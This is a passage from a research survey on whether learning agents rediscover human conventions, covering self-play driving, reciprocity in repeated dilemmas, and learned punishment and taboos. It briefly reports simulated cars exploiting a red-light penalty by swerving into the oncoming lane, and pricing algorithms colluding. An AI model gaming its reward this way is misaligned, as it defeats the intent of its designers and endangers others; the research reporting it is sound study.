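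The cars received the traffic signal as a number (0, 0.5 or 1) instead of a colour, and had to learn what to do for each value. To draw their graphs, the researchers watched each trained population and worked out which values it treated as red, yellow and green. So the cars rediscovered stopping at a signal, but people supplied the signal and matched its values to human colours afterwards.

Something similar happened on the highway, where the researchers gave some cars more powerful engines than others. The cars sorted themselves into lanes by speed, as human drivers do, with the faster ones on the right. This matches the convention on British motorways but is the opposite of the one in Germany and the United States, where slower traffic is supposed to keep right.

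### The argument from symmetry

One can derive the pattern in these results without running a simulation. In a simulated world with left-right symmetry, swapping left and right everywhere leaves the rules and rewards unchanged, every starting condition is as likely as its mirror image, and the learning algorithm treats the two sides alike.

1. Take any training run that ends with everyone driving on the left. Its outcome depends on random draws, such as the network's initial weights, the cars' starting positions and the exploratory moves they make.
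2. Now mirror every one of those draws. By assumption, the mirrored draws are exactly as probable as the originals.
3. The training run they produce is the mirror image of the first, so it ends with everyone driving on the right.
4. Every left-hand run therefore has an equally probable right-hand twin. If all runs settle on one side or the other, each side has a probability of one half.

None of these steps depends on network size or training length, since a longer run has an equally long twin. More computation can make the cars better drivers, but the probability stays at one half.

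The chance of matching all ten independent two-way conventions is then about one in 1,024, the same as for the ten institutional details earlier.

Doing 1,024 training runs is affordable, and on average one of them would produce the human set of conventions. But identifying that run takes ten bits of information about humans, which no amount of training produces. These conventions therefore cannot be learned without human data, though ten bits is so little that the required amount could be tiny.

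### Where the argument breaks

The argument is valid, so any objection has to be to its assumptions, and real cases often violate them.

Training may lead agents to one outcome even when another would earn them more. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested a version of the stag hunt, a standard game about risky cooperation. Two agents share a grid with two plants and a stag. Stepping on a plant earns 1 point. If both agents step on the stag at the same moment, each earns 5 points, but an agent that steps on it alone earns nothing. Agents trained by ordinary self-play did not learn to hunt together in any of the researchers' runs. Early in training, neither agent is skilled enough to be a useful hunting partner, so both learn to pick plants and keep doing so.

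The odds there were far from one half, and they favoured the worse convention. If the human group hunts, a learner of this kind will almost certainly not learn to hunt. This failure differs from driving on the wrong side because hunting is the better convention, and a learner that explored more effectively could discover that by itself. The researchers trained hunting partners without imitation by temporarily changing the payoffs. When they gave a newcomer a moderate number of observations of hunters, it often learned to hunt even under the original payoffs.

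The labels may not be interchangeable either. Pal and colleagues' cars received the three signal states as the numbers 0, 0.5 and 1, with 0.75 for "no signal", and a neural network may more easily learn similar responses to similar numbers. Three states can stand for red, yellow and green in six ways, so if the labels were interchangeable, the cars would match a given human assignment one time in six. The programmer's choice of numbers can change those odds, though there's no particular reason why it should favour human custom.

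The rules are also probably not independent. Once a country drives on the right, it makes sense for traffic to go round a roundabout anticlockwise and for pedestrians to look left first. Ten traffic rules may involve only three or four free choices, which would make matching all ten by chance far more likely than 1 in 1,024. Pal and colleagues' highway may happen to lack a link of this kind. On an ordinary two-way road, the slow lane is usually the one farthest from oncoming traffic, but their highway had no oncoming traffic.

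Finally, agents may be able to use a cue from the situation. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) proposes that agents break the ties Other-Play can't by using what they are both attending to in the current episode. Two drivers who meet at a narrow bridge do something similar when they make eye contact and one waves the other through. But this settles only that encounter, and drivers rounding a blind bend need to know which side to keep to before they can see each other.

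### GIGAFLOW and its nine reward terms

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) reports a much larger experiment, which provides the strongest evidence for learning to drive from scratch. Its simulator, GIGAFLOW, produces 42 years of driving experience per hour on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres in self-play and trained without human driving data. It then beat the previous best results on three independent benchmarks, including tests in real-world scenes with recorded human drivers. In simulation it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

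This result should not have happened if human driving consisted largely of arbitrary customs. So either most of what matters in driving serves a practical purpose, or the system learned the customs some other way.

Some of them did get in through the reward. According to Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, GIGAFLOW needed nine individually tuned reward terms, along with several techniques for randomising the simulated world. A close relative shows what such terms look like. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed GIGAFLOW's recipe on a detailed map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to put their system on the road. Their cars got points for:

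- reaching each waypoint on the route;
- staying near the centre of the lane;
- pointing the way the lane runs;
- keeping moving in that direction.

The cars lost points for hitting another vehicle, hitting the edge of the road, crossing the stop line at a red light, and accelerating or braking too hard. The training code varied the weight of most reward terms from car to car, so that the traffic contained both careful and reckless drivers.

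It is unsurprising that the cars keep to the correct side. The map gives each lane a direction, the reward favours following it, and nine in ten cars start out facing the right way, so the symmetry between left- and right-hand driving was broken before training began. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* is right that training used no human driving data, but a lane map is also a human record, at least if that term covers any trace of human behaviour or thought.

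*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) introduces NOMAD, a method that adapts a driving policy to an unfamiliar city by self-play on that city's map, with no recordings of local drivers. The method may work partly because the map already contains many local conventions, such as lane directions and stop line positions.

The more informative results are about rules that the reward left out. Sisask and colleagues built test scenes to check several of them:

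| Rule | What the cars did |
|---|---|
| Turn from the correct lane | Correct in 127 of 128 scenes |
| Give way at a stop line on a side road | The car on the main road gave way instead in 59% of 63 scenes |
| Stop for a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk | Stopped in 39% of 64 scenes |
| Let a pedestrian who is already crossing go first | Did so in 85% of scenes, mostly by driving past behind them |

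The first result looks like a discovery, although the waypoints may have helped, since the researchers generated them from a map of legal lane connections. The stop lines are a better test. On a real road, the driver behind the line waits for the other. The cars never collided in the tests, so they somehow settled who would wait, but the car behind the line went first slightly more than half the time, which is close to chance. Hiding the lines from the cars changed their behaviour in only one of the 63 scenes, so they had learned to avoid collisions without relying on the lines.

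Rewarding a rule directly can also cause problems. The penalty for running a red light applied to crossing a stop line that covered only the lane entering the intersection, so some cars learned to swing into the oncoming lane and drive round it. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations in a standard simulator and attributed about 16% to this trick. Most of the rest occurred because the two simulators define a violation differently.

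Sisask and colleagues suggest larger models and longer training as one remedy. Their model had about a tenth as many parameters as GIGAFLOW's and scored 29 out of 100 on one benchmark, compared with GIGAFLOW's 93. GIGAFLOW also rarely ran red lights, even though its red-light reward was apparently very similar, so scale might well fix some of these faults. Scale seems less likely to teach cars to respect stop lines, because they can drive perfectly well while ignoring them. Sisask and colleagues would like to reward giving way at such lines, but they have not found a general way to compute whether a car has given way. For rules like that, they suggest adding human data.

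### Thirty minutes of human driving

*SPACeR* (2025) also identifies divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play drivers on real roads, and addresses it by rewarding agents for driving like a large model of human driving. Cornelisse and colleagues wanted to know how small the human contribution could be.

They avoided GIGAFLOW's long list of rewards on purpose. Their cars got 1 point for reaching the goal, lost 1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and got nothing for anything else. They then added human driving in two steps. First they trained a small network, the anchor, to imitate a sample of recorded driving by expert human drivers. Then they trained a new policy from scratch in self-play, with a penalty added to the usual training loss:

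0.075 · KL(τ ‖ π)

As with the human-anchored Diplomacy agents, τ is the imitator and π is the policy in training. Their order is reversed here, so the penalty is heaviest when the policy assigns little probability to an action a human driver would probably take. Each policy trained on 20 billion steps of simulated driving, or about 63 years, in about 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

The researchers tested the policy by having it control one car in each of 10,000 recorded scenes it had not seen in training, while everyone else followed their recorded paths. A collision counted as the car's fault if the car was moving towards a vehicle in front of it. The last row of the table shows SMART, a leading imitation model trained on the full Waymo dataset without self-play.

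| Human driving used | Training | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | self-play | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | self-play with anchor | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | self-play with anchor | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | self-play with anchor | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | self-play with anchor | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| 52 days | imitation | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

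Adding half an hour of human driving data to training cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data barely reduced them further. The resulting collision rate was less than half that of the imitation model, which was trained on 2,500 times as much human data. The remaining at-fault collisions were also milder, with 2.0% changing the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23.3% without the human data.

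With ten minutes of human data, at-fault collisions fell, but total collisions rose from 2.7% to 3.9%. The size of the rise is uncertain because the figures vary by around half a percentage point between runs. Total collisions probably rose because the anchor, an imitator trained on those ten minutes, drove too badly to be worth staying close to. Driving by itself among the recorded cars, it finished its trip without an accident only 24% of the time. Every anchored policy also left the road slightly more often than the policy with no anchor, even when human data helped overall.

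Thirty minutes of human data may not be enough to teach a policy driving conventions, because in Cornelisse and colleagues' results, speed changed most. Policies trained without human data reached their goals in 3.8 seconds, while those anchored to human data took 6.4. Measured along the road, the policies trained without human data were on average 13.3 metres from where the human driver had been at the same moment, compared with 5.6 metres for the anchored ones. The sideways gap shrank less, from 2.4 metres to 1.3.

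The haste came from the training method. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, here by 1% per step, so arriving 26 steps later reduces the reward's value at the start of the trip by about 23%. Human drivers want to arrive on time but don't usually care about saving two and a half seconds. Much of the correction from the thirty minutes therefore made up for a crude reward, which a designer could have fixed by other means, as GIGAFLOW's did. The other changes, such as longer following distances and yielding at intersections, reflect both caution and custom, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

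Humans contributed more than the thirty minutes. The road maps came from the Waymo recordings, as did each car's starting position and its goal, which was where the real car had ended up. A car that starts in the correct lane and has to reach a spot further along it has already been shown which side to drive on. The researchers used up to 50,000 of these nine-second scenes, or 125 hours of traffic, taking the layout and the end points but not the driving. With the thirty-minute anchor unchanged, at-fault collisions fell from 14% with 10 scenes to 0.7% with 50,000.

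The test also has a weakness, because a replayed driver can't react and will drive into a car that a real person would have braked for. It is therefore biased against any policy that expects others to give way, whether or not humans would. Cornelisse and colleagues also tested their policies among simulated drivers who adjust their speed to keep a safe gap, using the 200 scenes with the most interaction. Against replayed humans in those scenes, the thirty-minute anchor cut at-fault collisions from 4.9% to 2.6%. Against drivers who could react, it cut them from 3.8% to 2.8%, while the three-hour anchor cut them only to 3.6%. Some of the benefit of human data seems to come from helping policies cope with traffic that won't give way. Nobody has yet tested these policies among real drivers, and the researchers call transfer to the road an open question.

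Anchoring also faces a principled objection. *TerraZero* (2026), which trains drivers without any demonstrations, criticises an earlier version of the method for tying behaviour to recorded driving instead of letting self-play explore beyond it. Sutton might agree. But on a road shared with people, a new way of driving is better only if they can predict it. That constraint would not apply on a motorway reserved for automated cars.

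## Reciprocity: whether learners find it in repeated dilemmas

Drivers rarely gain from hitting each other, but when people lend tools, share food or trade, someone who takes without giving back comes out ahead, at least in the short term. The best-known solution is reciprocity, which means treating others as they have treated you. Even someone who doubts that a learner would invent the English jury can expect it to discover reciprocity, because reciprocity is useful to any agents that meet repeatedly. If interaction alone can produce the functional core of any institution, it should produce this one.

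### What a second round changes

Game theorists study the problem with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect before seeing the other's choice. The Axelrod library's *Background to Axelrod's Tournament* gives the points that Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, used in his computer tournaments in the 1980s:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
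| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, A scores more by defecting whatever B does (5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if B defects). The same is true for B, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and each gets 1 when both could have had 3 by cooperating.

Suppose that after each round, the same two players meet again with probability δ. Both play grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects.

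1. A player who always cooperates expects 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ).
2. A player who defects now gets 5, and then 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ).
3. Cooperating is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 1/2.

So the threat of permanent retaliation sustains cooperation once another round is at least as likely as not.

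The calculation assumes that the players recognise each other, remember what happened in earlier rounds, and don't know which round is the last. If both know that the game ends after round 100, neither has a reason to cooperate in round 100, so neither has anything to lose by defecting in round 99, and so on back to the start.

### The folk theorem

Threats can hold many other arrangements in place. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, set out the general result, which game theorists had known for years before anyone published it. If the players care enough about the future, any achievable set of average scores can come from some equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold that player down to. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that with two players this still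 holds when threats are limited to punishments that the punisher would want to carry out.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee at least 1 point per round by always defecting. If B always cooperates and A defects every other round, A averages 4 points per round and B averages 1.5. If A would respond to any defection by B with permanent defection, a patient B does better to keep cooperating. Constant defection by both players is also an equilibrium, however patient they are.

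The theorem therefore shows that reciprocity can sustain cooperation, but gives no reason to expect that learners will come to cooperate. People often don't, even when cooperation could be an equilibrium. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled laboratory experiments from 15 papers, in which 2,415 participants played repeated dilemmas against one partner after another. By the seventh partner, 49% cooperated in the first round when cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 14% when it could not.

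Fear of being the only cooperator explains part of the shortfall. People cooperated more when cooperating was still the better choice against a partner equally likely to play grim trigger or to defect every time. With Axelrod's payoffs, this condition raises the required δ from 0.5 to 0.6. But in the experiments that met it, only 56% cooperated.

### Axelrod's tournaments and his simulated evolution

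Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for the repeated dilemma and had every program play every other. The first tournament had 14 entries plus a program that moved at random. Anatol Rapoport's tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod circulated the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries from six countries, and tit-for-tat won again.

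Tit-for-tat had competed only against other strategies that people had devised. In *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1987) then tested whether a blind search would discover it. He wrote each strategy as a string of 70 letters, each C (cooperate) or D (defect), which allows about 10²¹ strategies. Sixty-four letters gave the response to each possible history of the last three rounds, and the other six gave an imaginary history for the start of the game. Each run began with 20 random strings. In every generation, the strings played 151-round games against eight fixed opponents. Higher scorers had more offspring, which inherited a mix of their parents' letters, with a few changed at random.

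After 50 generations, the typical strategy scored about as well as tit-for-tat. About 95% of the time, the evolved rules made the choice that tit-for-tat would have made. In 11 of the 40 runs, the typical strategy did substantially better than tit-for-tat by defecting on the first move to test whether it could exploit its opponent. Axelrod doubted that these strategies would do well elsewhere, since they depended on one exploitable opponent always being present.

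Some of what evolved was arbitrary. The six letters for the imaginary history soon became fixed within each population, but they differed between populations. It didn't matter which history became fixed, as long as the rest of the strategy could adapt to it.

The eight opponents were entries that people had written for the second tournament, so they count as a human record by the definition used here. Seven of them would cooperate almost throughout with a player that reciprocated. In ten further runs, the evolving strategies played only each other, so there was no human record. Cooperation fell at first, because random strategies don't respond to what others do and the best reply to an unresponsive player is to defect. After about ten or twenty generations, a few strategies appeared that returned cooperation when they met it. They did well with one another, lost little to the defectors, and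 spread. This is the best early evidence that reciprocity can arise from interaction alone, though Axelrod had supplied the long games and the memory.

### Why ordinary learners defect

Reinforcement learners facing the same problem often get stuck where Axelrod's populations started. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents on a dilemma in which each agent scored −1 if both cooperated and −2 if both defected, while a lone defector scored 0 and its victim −3. Each agent's strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

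Grim trigger can sustain cooperation in this game when δ is at least 1/2, as before. The researchers set δ to 0.96, well above that threshold, yet ordinary learners defected almost constantly, averaging −1.98 points a round.

An ordinary learner treats its partner as a fixed part of its environment. An untrained partner's next move barely depends on what the learner just did, so defecting scores better and both agents drift towards it. Once both defect, an agent that cooperates alone only loses points. Axelrod's populations probably escaped mutual defection because they always contained a few unusual strategies that could meet each other, which a pair of learners lacks.

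Foerster and colleagues' method, LOLA, gives each agent a forecast of its partner's learning. If θ¹ and θ² are the two agents' strategies and V¹ and V² their expected scores, an ordinary learner adjusts θ¹ to raise V¹(θ¹, θ²). A LOLA agent tries to raise

V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² = η · ∂V²/∂θ²

Δθ² is the change the partner would make by taking one step of size η towards a higher score for itself. That step depends on θ¹, because what the partner learns depends on how the agent treats it. An agent that always defects teaches its partner to defect, while one that rewards cooperation teaches its partner to cooperate, and then benefits from that cooperation. The learning rule accounts for this effect by adding one term to the usual update.

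The table shows the results of 50 training runs for each method. In the first two rows, the researchers calculated the expected scores exactly, and in the last two the agents estimated them from games they had played.

| Method | Consistent with tit-for-tat | Average points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning, exact | 20.8% | −1.98 |
| LOLA, exact | 81.0% | −1.06 |
| Ordinary learning, estimated | 20.0% | −1.98 |
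| LOLA, estimated | 66.4% | −1.17 |

In a second game, a red agent and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Ordinary learners took whatever they could reach. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time, or about 60% if they had to infer the partner's strategy from its behaviour instead of reading its parameters.

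Access to a partner's parameters is a lot to give a learner, and LOLA's forecast of how the partner will learn is also wrong when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) points out that each agent assumes the other is an ordinary learner that it can steer without being steered in return.

Ordinary learning can sometimes reach cooperation. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) studied Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each situation. They proved that an agent playing a copy of itself can leave constant defection if its starting estimates are optimistic enough. Defection earns less than the agent estimated, so it tries cooperating and ends up with a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates whenever both players made the same choice in the last round.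 In the simplest version of the proof, which has no random exploration, the two copies always choose alike, so neither gets the chance to exploit the other, as a learner among strangers would. Bertrand and colleagues also proved a version with some exploration and saw similar behaviour in neural networks.

When the players are rival shops, reciprocity between them is called collusion. There is evidence from German petrol stations that pricing software raised profit margins only if several competitors used it. Reciprocity between sellers may therefore harm the drivers who buy from them.

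### Training against varied partners

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) dropped LOLA's built-in forecast. They trained neural networks that read the whole history of the current match and could therefore adapt during it. Each agent played half its matches against another learner and half against simple opponents defined by five randomly drawn cooperation probabilities. Agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced.

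With two different training algorithms, the agents learned to cooperate. They fell into mutual defection if the researchers removed the random opponents, and also if they told each agent at the start who its partner was. Weis and colleagues traced the cause in stages:

1. Random opponents reward an agent for quickly working out whom it is playing and switching to the best reply.
2. An agent that adapts like this is open to extortion. When the researchers froze one and trained a new agent against it, the newcomer learned to push it into cooperating on unfair terms.
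3. When two extorters meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and further training reinforces the result.

An agent that is told who its partner is doesn't need to learn to recognise it, and the later steps towards reciprocity then don't follow. So recognising a partner within a match helps reciprocity develop, but labelling the partner's strategy can hinder it.

The matches lasted exactly 100 rounds, and in theory cooperation breaks down when players know which round is last. Weis and colleagues say that 100 rounds are enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end. A much larger network might learn to count the rounds and defect in the last few, and then in earlier ones. In the laboratory games that Dal Bó and Fréchette surveyed, people's cooperation typically collapses as a known end approaches. More computation could therefore reduce cooperation in this setting.

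*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) builds much more into its agent. The agent predicts how its partner will respond to each action, then evaluates the outcome as if it were in the partner's place. It learns one policy that adds this imagined score to its own and another that subtracts it, and a switching rule inspired by tit-for-tat chooses between them. One such agent can get ordinary learners to cooperate when they would otherwise defect. This is a useful way to get cooperation, but the designers wrote the reciprocity into the switching rule.

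### One purpose, several rules

Grim trigger, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift all reward cooperation and punish defection, so by the loosest standard of rediscovery any of them would count. They differ in how they forgive. Suppose two cooperating players use Axelrod's payoffs and one of them defects once by mistake:

| Pair | What follows | Average per round for each player, long run |
|---|---|---|
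| Both grim trigger | Defection for good | 1 |
| Both tit-for-tat | They take turns defecting | 2.5 |
| Both win-stay, lose-shift | One round of mutual defection, then cooperation | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat with win-stay, lose-shift | A repeating three-round cycle with no mutual cooperation | 2 |

Both players in the last pair reciprocate, but they do worse than either strategy does when paired with itself. The form of reciprocity matters here as well as its function, much as the form of the code mattered for Hanabi players whose codes clashed.

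A forgiving rule is not necessarily stable. With Axelrod's payoffs, win-stay, lose-shift narrowly fails to be an equilibrium. A player who defects once gains 2 points immediately, loses 2 in the next round when both players defect, and then returns to cooperation. Because the next round might not happen, the expected loss is smaller than the gain. Tit-for-tat is stable only if δ, the probability of another round, is at least 2/3. Below that, a partner gains by alternating between defection and cooperation.

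### Whether the designer supplies the answer

In all these experiments, the designers decided that the players would meet again. Foerster and colleagues say they chose a high δ because cooperation is known to need a long horizon. Designers also make recognition easy by putting two players in a match that neither can leave. Morri and colleagues use only two players partly because it is then clear who defected. In a town of thousands, a cheat may never meet the same victim twice, so cooperation has to rest on reputation or on punishment by third parties. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) includes a test of reputation in which agents cannot reciprocate directly, but the designers had to give them a way to send signals.

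Repetition and recognition don't build in reciprocity, because they are equally compatible with constant defection, and ordinary learners given both usually defected. Random opponents don't build it in either, since a uniform draw doesn't favour reciprocators. LOLA comes closer, but its formula has no term for cooperation, and in matching pennies, a game of pure conflict, the same rule led agents to the correct equilibrium of choosing heads or tails at random. Morri and colleagues' switch does build in reciprocity.

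A defender of learning from scratch can reply that humans evolved with the same help. Our ancestors lived among people they would see again, could tell them apart, remembered who had cheated them, and had neighbours of varied character, yet nobody dismisses human reciprocity as a trick for that reason. A simulator without these features would be a poor model of any society, so including them is arguably no different from including gravity in a simulator for robots.

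That is a good reply for repetition and recognition, but it changes the claim. Reciprocity now depends on a particular kind of world and learner as well as on interaction, and most of the work above is about finding which kinds. Evolution had no target, whereas researchers know what tit-for-tat looks like and can adjust the horizon, the memory and the mix of partners until something like it appears. A fairer test would fix a wide range of worlds in advance, train ordinary learners in all of them, and count how many end up reciprocating.

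## Punishment, taboo and etiquette: rules that penalties can hold in place

Among strangers, where reciprocity is little help, people often turn to third-party punishment, in which bystanders who were not harmed scold, shun or fine whoever broke the rule. Such penalties can make honesty the better choice, but they can do the same for almost any other behavior, which makes it hard to deduce a society's rules from the problems those rules solve.

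### Why penalties work for any rule

*Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) models groups whose members can punish each other. Once enough people punish a behaviour, and also punish those who let it pass, avoiding it becomes the better choice, whatever the behaviour is. The paper's examples of what a group could enforce are "wearing a tie, being kind to animals, or eating the brains of dead relatives".

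Suppose that obeying a rule lowers a person's payoff by 1, and that ten neighbours will each impose a penalty of 0.2 on anyone who breaks it. Breaking the rule avoids that loss but brings penalties totalling 10 × 0.2 = 2, so obeying is better by 1, whether or not the rule is useful.

A hypothetical group of eleven people illustrates this. Under a useful rule, each person's obedience adds 0.3 to everybody else's score. Under a pointless rule it adds nothing, and under a harmful rule it subtracts 0.3. The table gives one member's score when the other ten obey. Without any rule, everybody would score 0.

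| Rule | She obeys | She breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Useful** | 2 | 1 |
| **Pointless** | −1 | −2 |
| **Harmful** | −4 | −5 |

She does better by 1 in every row if she obeys, because the other ten affect her in the same way whatever she does. With these numbers, six punishers are enough to make obeying the better choice, and with five she does equally well either way.

The folk theorem gave a similar result for threats between two partners. In the driving experiments, the two options, left and right, were equally good, but penalties can keep a group at −4 when it could have had 0. So even a learner that knew exactly which rules would help a group couldn't work out which rules the group has.

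The freedom to leave limits the total burden of bad rules, but it doesn't remove every bad rule. If life outside the group is worth 0, nobody stays in a group with only the pointless rule, but people do stay in one that also has the useful rule, because the two together are worth 2 − 1 = 1.

### Who pays for the punishing

Punishing somebody takes time and may start a fight. Suppose each penalty lowers the punisher's payoff by 0.1, and each person accidentally breaks the rule in one round out of twenty. Someone who punishes every violation by ten others loses, on average, 10 × 1/20 × 0.1 = 0.05 per round. A neighbour who obeys the rule but never punishes avoids this loss and benefits equally from the good order.

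Second-order free riding means leaving enforcement to other people. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe punishment as a public good that cooperators who don't punish can exploit. If people copy whoever is doing best, punishers gradually disappear. Breaking the rule becomes worthwhile once an offender faces fewer than five punishers.

Boyd and Richerson answered with a strategy that also punishes people who fail to punish. Someone who doesn't punish then saves only 0.1 and loses 2, so the duty to punish becomes one more rule that penalties hold in place. The duty also applies to punishing non-punishers, so the group doesn't need an endless series of further rules.

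That explains how enforcement lasts once it is common, but not how it starts. A lone enforcer among ten people who ignore a pointless rule loses 1 by obeying it and another 1 by penalising all ten. Each of the ten loses only 0.2 from the penalty, less than the 1 they would lose by obeying, so none has a reason to change.

Researchers have proposed several ways past this. In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (2010), Boyd, Gintis and Bowles let punishers signal that they are willing to punish and act only when enough others have signalled too. Henrich and Boyd argued that a small tendency to conform can stabilise enforcement when people also punish non-punishers. In *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, Bowles and Gintis explore the idea that many humans are disposed to punish even when this leaves them worse off than others in their group.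 This idea has some support, since people punish non-cooperators even in encounters that will never be repeated (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, 2003).

A program that starts from random behaviour has no disposition to punish. Researchers who study norms in trained agents therefore usually give them a motive to do so, and what else they supply matters a good deal.

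### The poisonous berry

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) trained populations of twelve agents, each with its own neural network and no prior knowledge. Eight at a time played for 1,000 steps in a small two-dimensional world. It had plenty of berries, in 24 colours, and each berry was worth 4 points.

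Pink berries were poisonous. A hundred steps after eating one, an agent began to get only 1 point from each berry it ate. Nothing in its view showed that it was poisoned. Agents could also fire a beam that took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target.

The taboo worked through colour. An agent that ate a forbidden berry changed colour in the eyes of the others, though it could not see this itself. Hitting a marked agent earned the punisher 35 points, for a profit of 15 after the cost of the beam, and removed the mark. The target still lost 35, so each punishment cost the group 20 points overall. The researchers compared three versions of the world:

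- no berry was taboo, so punishing never paid;
- the pink berry was taboo;
- the pink berry and one harmless berry were both taboo.

Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid pink berries. By the time the harm began, an agent had eaten many other things and could not easily tell which had caused it. The training method also discounted rewards by 1% per step, so a loss a hundred steps away counted for only about 37% of its size. With a taboo, a penalty came much sooner after an agent ate the berry. Populations with one or two taboos learned to avoid the poisonous berries and earned more total reward than those without, even after subtracting the rewards lost through punishment.

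The agents learned the necessary skills in a particular order:

1. They stopped firing at unmarked agents, which cost both sides points.
2. They got better at catching marked agents, so the number of justified punishments rose.
3. They learned to avoid the taboo berries, and punishments fell again because there were fewer offenders.

Avoiding a berry doesn't pay until other agents reliably punish those who eat it, so the third step had to wait for the second.

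The pointless taboo helped. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods, and populations with two taboos earned more than those with one in the fourth, fifth and sixth, though the difference in the sixth is not significant after correcting for ten comparisons. The extra taboo produced more offenders early on, which gave agents more practice at punishing. Agents can use the same skill to chase and hit an offender whatever the offence, but they have to learn to avoid each kind of forbidden berry separately. Later in training, the populations with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total, although twice as many kinds were forbidden.

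To check this explanation, the researchers put single agents in an empty room with one object. Agents trained with two taboos were quicker to punish a marked agent and more reluctant to approach the poisonous berry. Among the 15 populations with one taboo, those that did more punishing early in training spent less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). With two taboos the correlation was −0.39, which could be due to chance.

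The designers chose the content of these rules. They decided which berries were taboo, and they removed the second-order problem by setting a generous reward for punishing offenders. Köster and colleagues say they didn't model where rules come from or prove that punishment would evolve. The agents themselves learned how to enforce the rules and how to comply with them.

The agents could tell the useful taboo from the useless one only by connecting pink berries with the later harm, which they couldn't do unaided. A better learner might make that connection and so rediscover the reason for the pink taboo without help from society. But even the best learner would have to see how others reacted to learn that the harmless berries were forbidden too.

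### Letting the agents choose the rule

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, removed the fixed list of taboos. Their agents work like this:

1. Whenever one agent is close enough to zap another, the system records a decision. Zapping counts as disapproval, and holding fire counts as approval.
2. Every agent receives the full record, including what the deciding agent could see. This amounts to perfect gossip.
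3. Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a component that predicts whether the group would disapprove of the behaviour in view.
4. A built-in motive pushes the agent to punish what the group disapproves of.

Early zaps are more or less random. If a few happen to land on agents doing the same thing, the classifiers learn the pattern, more agents punish that behaviour, and the pattern gets stronger. The same kind of drift turned a 51% majority for handshakes into a universal custom. In two tasks where agents were tempted to leave the work to others, Vinitsky and colleagues found that the resulting norms reduced free riding, led agents to cooperate in the same way, and raised their scores. However, another norm would sometimes have served the group better.

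Here early accidents among the agents determined the content of the rules. The designers still decided which actions counted as sanctions, made every sanction public and gave the agents a motivation to join in. They also made agents change colour according to their recent behaviour, so that others could recognise an offender afterwards. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to meeting a child with chocolate on its face after a cookie has gone missing.

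Another approach is to have agents reason about rules explicitly. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built agents that assume most others follow some shared set of rules. If an agent sees somebody pass up an apple that she would obviously like, it considers a rule against taking the apple more probable. Groups whose members began with different beliefs could converge on one set of rules, partly because agents tried out rules they weren't yet sure of. These agents needed far less experience than agents that learn from sanctions by trial and error. But they could only learn rules from a space the researchers had defined, which included rules such as paying whoever cleans the river within 30 steps.

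| Experiment | What the designers supplied | What the agents settled |
|---|---|---|
| Köster and colleagues | the taboos and a reward for punishing | how to punish and how to stay out of trouble |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | public sanctions and a motive to punish with the group | which behaviour to punish |
| Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan | the range of possible rules and a motive to comply | which of those rules to follow |

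The norms of the agents with the most freedom depended most on luck. Where the rules resemble human ones, such as the duty to pay a cleaner, the resemblance came from the menu of options the agents were given.

### Pointless rules as a test of enforcement

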